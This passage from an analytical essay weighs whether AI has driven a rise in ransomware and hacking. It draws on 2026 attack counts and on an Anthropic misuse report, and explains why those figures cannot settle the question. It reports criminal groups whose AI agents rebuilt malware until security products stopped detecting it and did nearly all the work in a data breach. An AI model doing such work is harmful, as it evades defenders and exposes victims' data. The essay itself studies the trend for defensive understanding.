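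Speed can matter more than money or secrecy. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose agents monitored whether security products detected its software and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. Suppose such software works for two weeks before defenders detect it, and people then need two weeks to rebuild it. The group can operate half the time. If agents rebuild it in a day, the group can operate 93% of the time, which almost doubles its capacity to attack even if its budget stays the same.

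### Whether attacks have risen

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, have risen to record levels. The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter of 2026, more than in any earlier quarter (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). The security company NCC counted 1,073 victims in August alone (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*). That is well above Comparitech's monthly average of 876, so either August was unusually bad or the two firms count differently. Counts of claimed attacks also include any that criminals invent and miss victims who pay before the attack becomes public.

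The rise fits the argument that cheaper attacks mean more attacks, but the totals cannot show that AI caused it. Figures for attacks that involve AI seem more relevant, but they can rise even when the total does not. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, found that they nearly doubled in a year. If criminals made 1,000 attacks in each of two years and used AI in 100 of them the first year and 200 the next, attacks with AI would have doubled with no increase in the number of victims.

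CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026) has the same problem, because the 84% doesn't show how many attacks would have happened without AI. If the 84% applied to the 2,627 attacks Comparitech counted that quarter, the number that would have happened anyway could be anywhere from about 420, if every AI-linked attack depended on AI, to all 2,627, if AI only saved the criminals some work.

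More detailed data could help distinguish the possible causes. If lower costs are the cause, many of the additional victims should be small, because large ones were already worth attacking. If AI has given new people the ability to attack, more attacks should come from people with no record of earlier attacks. If AI mainly saves attackers time, established groups should each attack more victims.

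The individual cases fit the last two explanations best, although Anthropic chose them because they were notable and says they are not typical. They include individuals running large campaigns alone, and affiliates of ShinyHunters, an established criminal group, working faster and on a larger scale. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they organised agents to work together, rather than by their technical skill. The number of bans is a poor measure of the number of attacks, because it also depends on how hard Anthropic looks for misuse.

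Harm can grow even if the number of attacks does not. In a single break-in at a software provider, a ShinyHunters affiliate took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.
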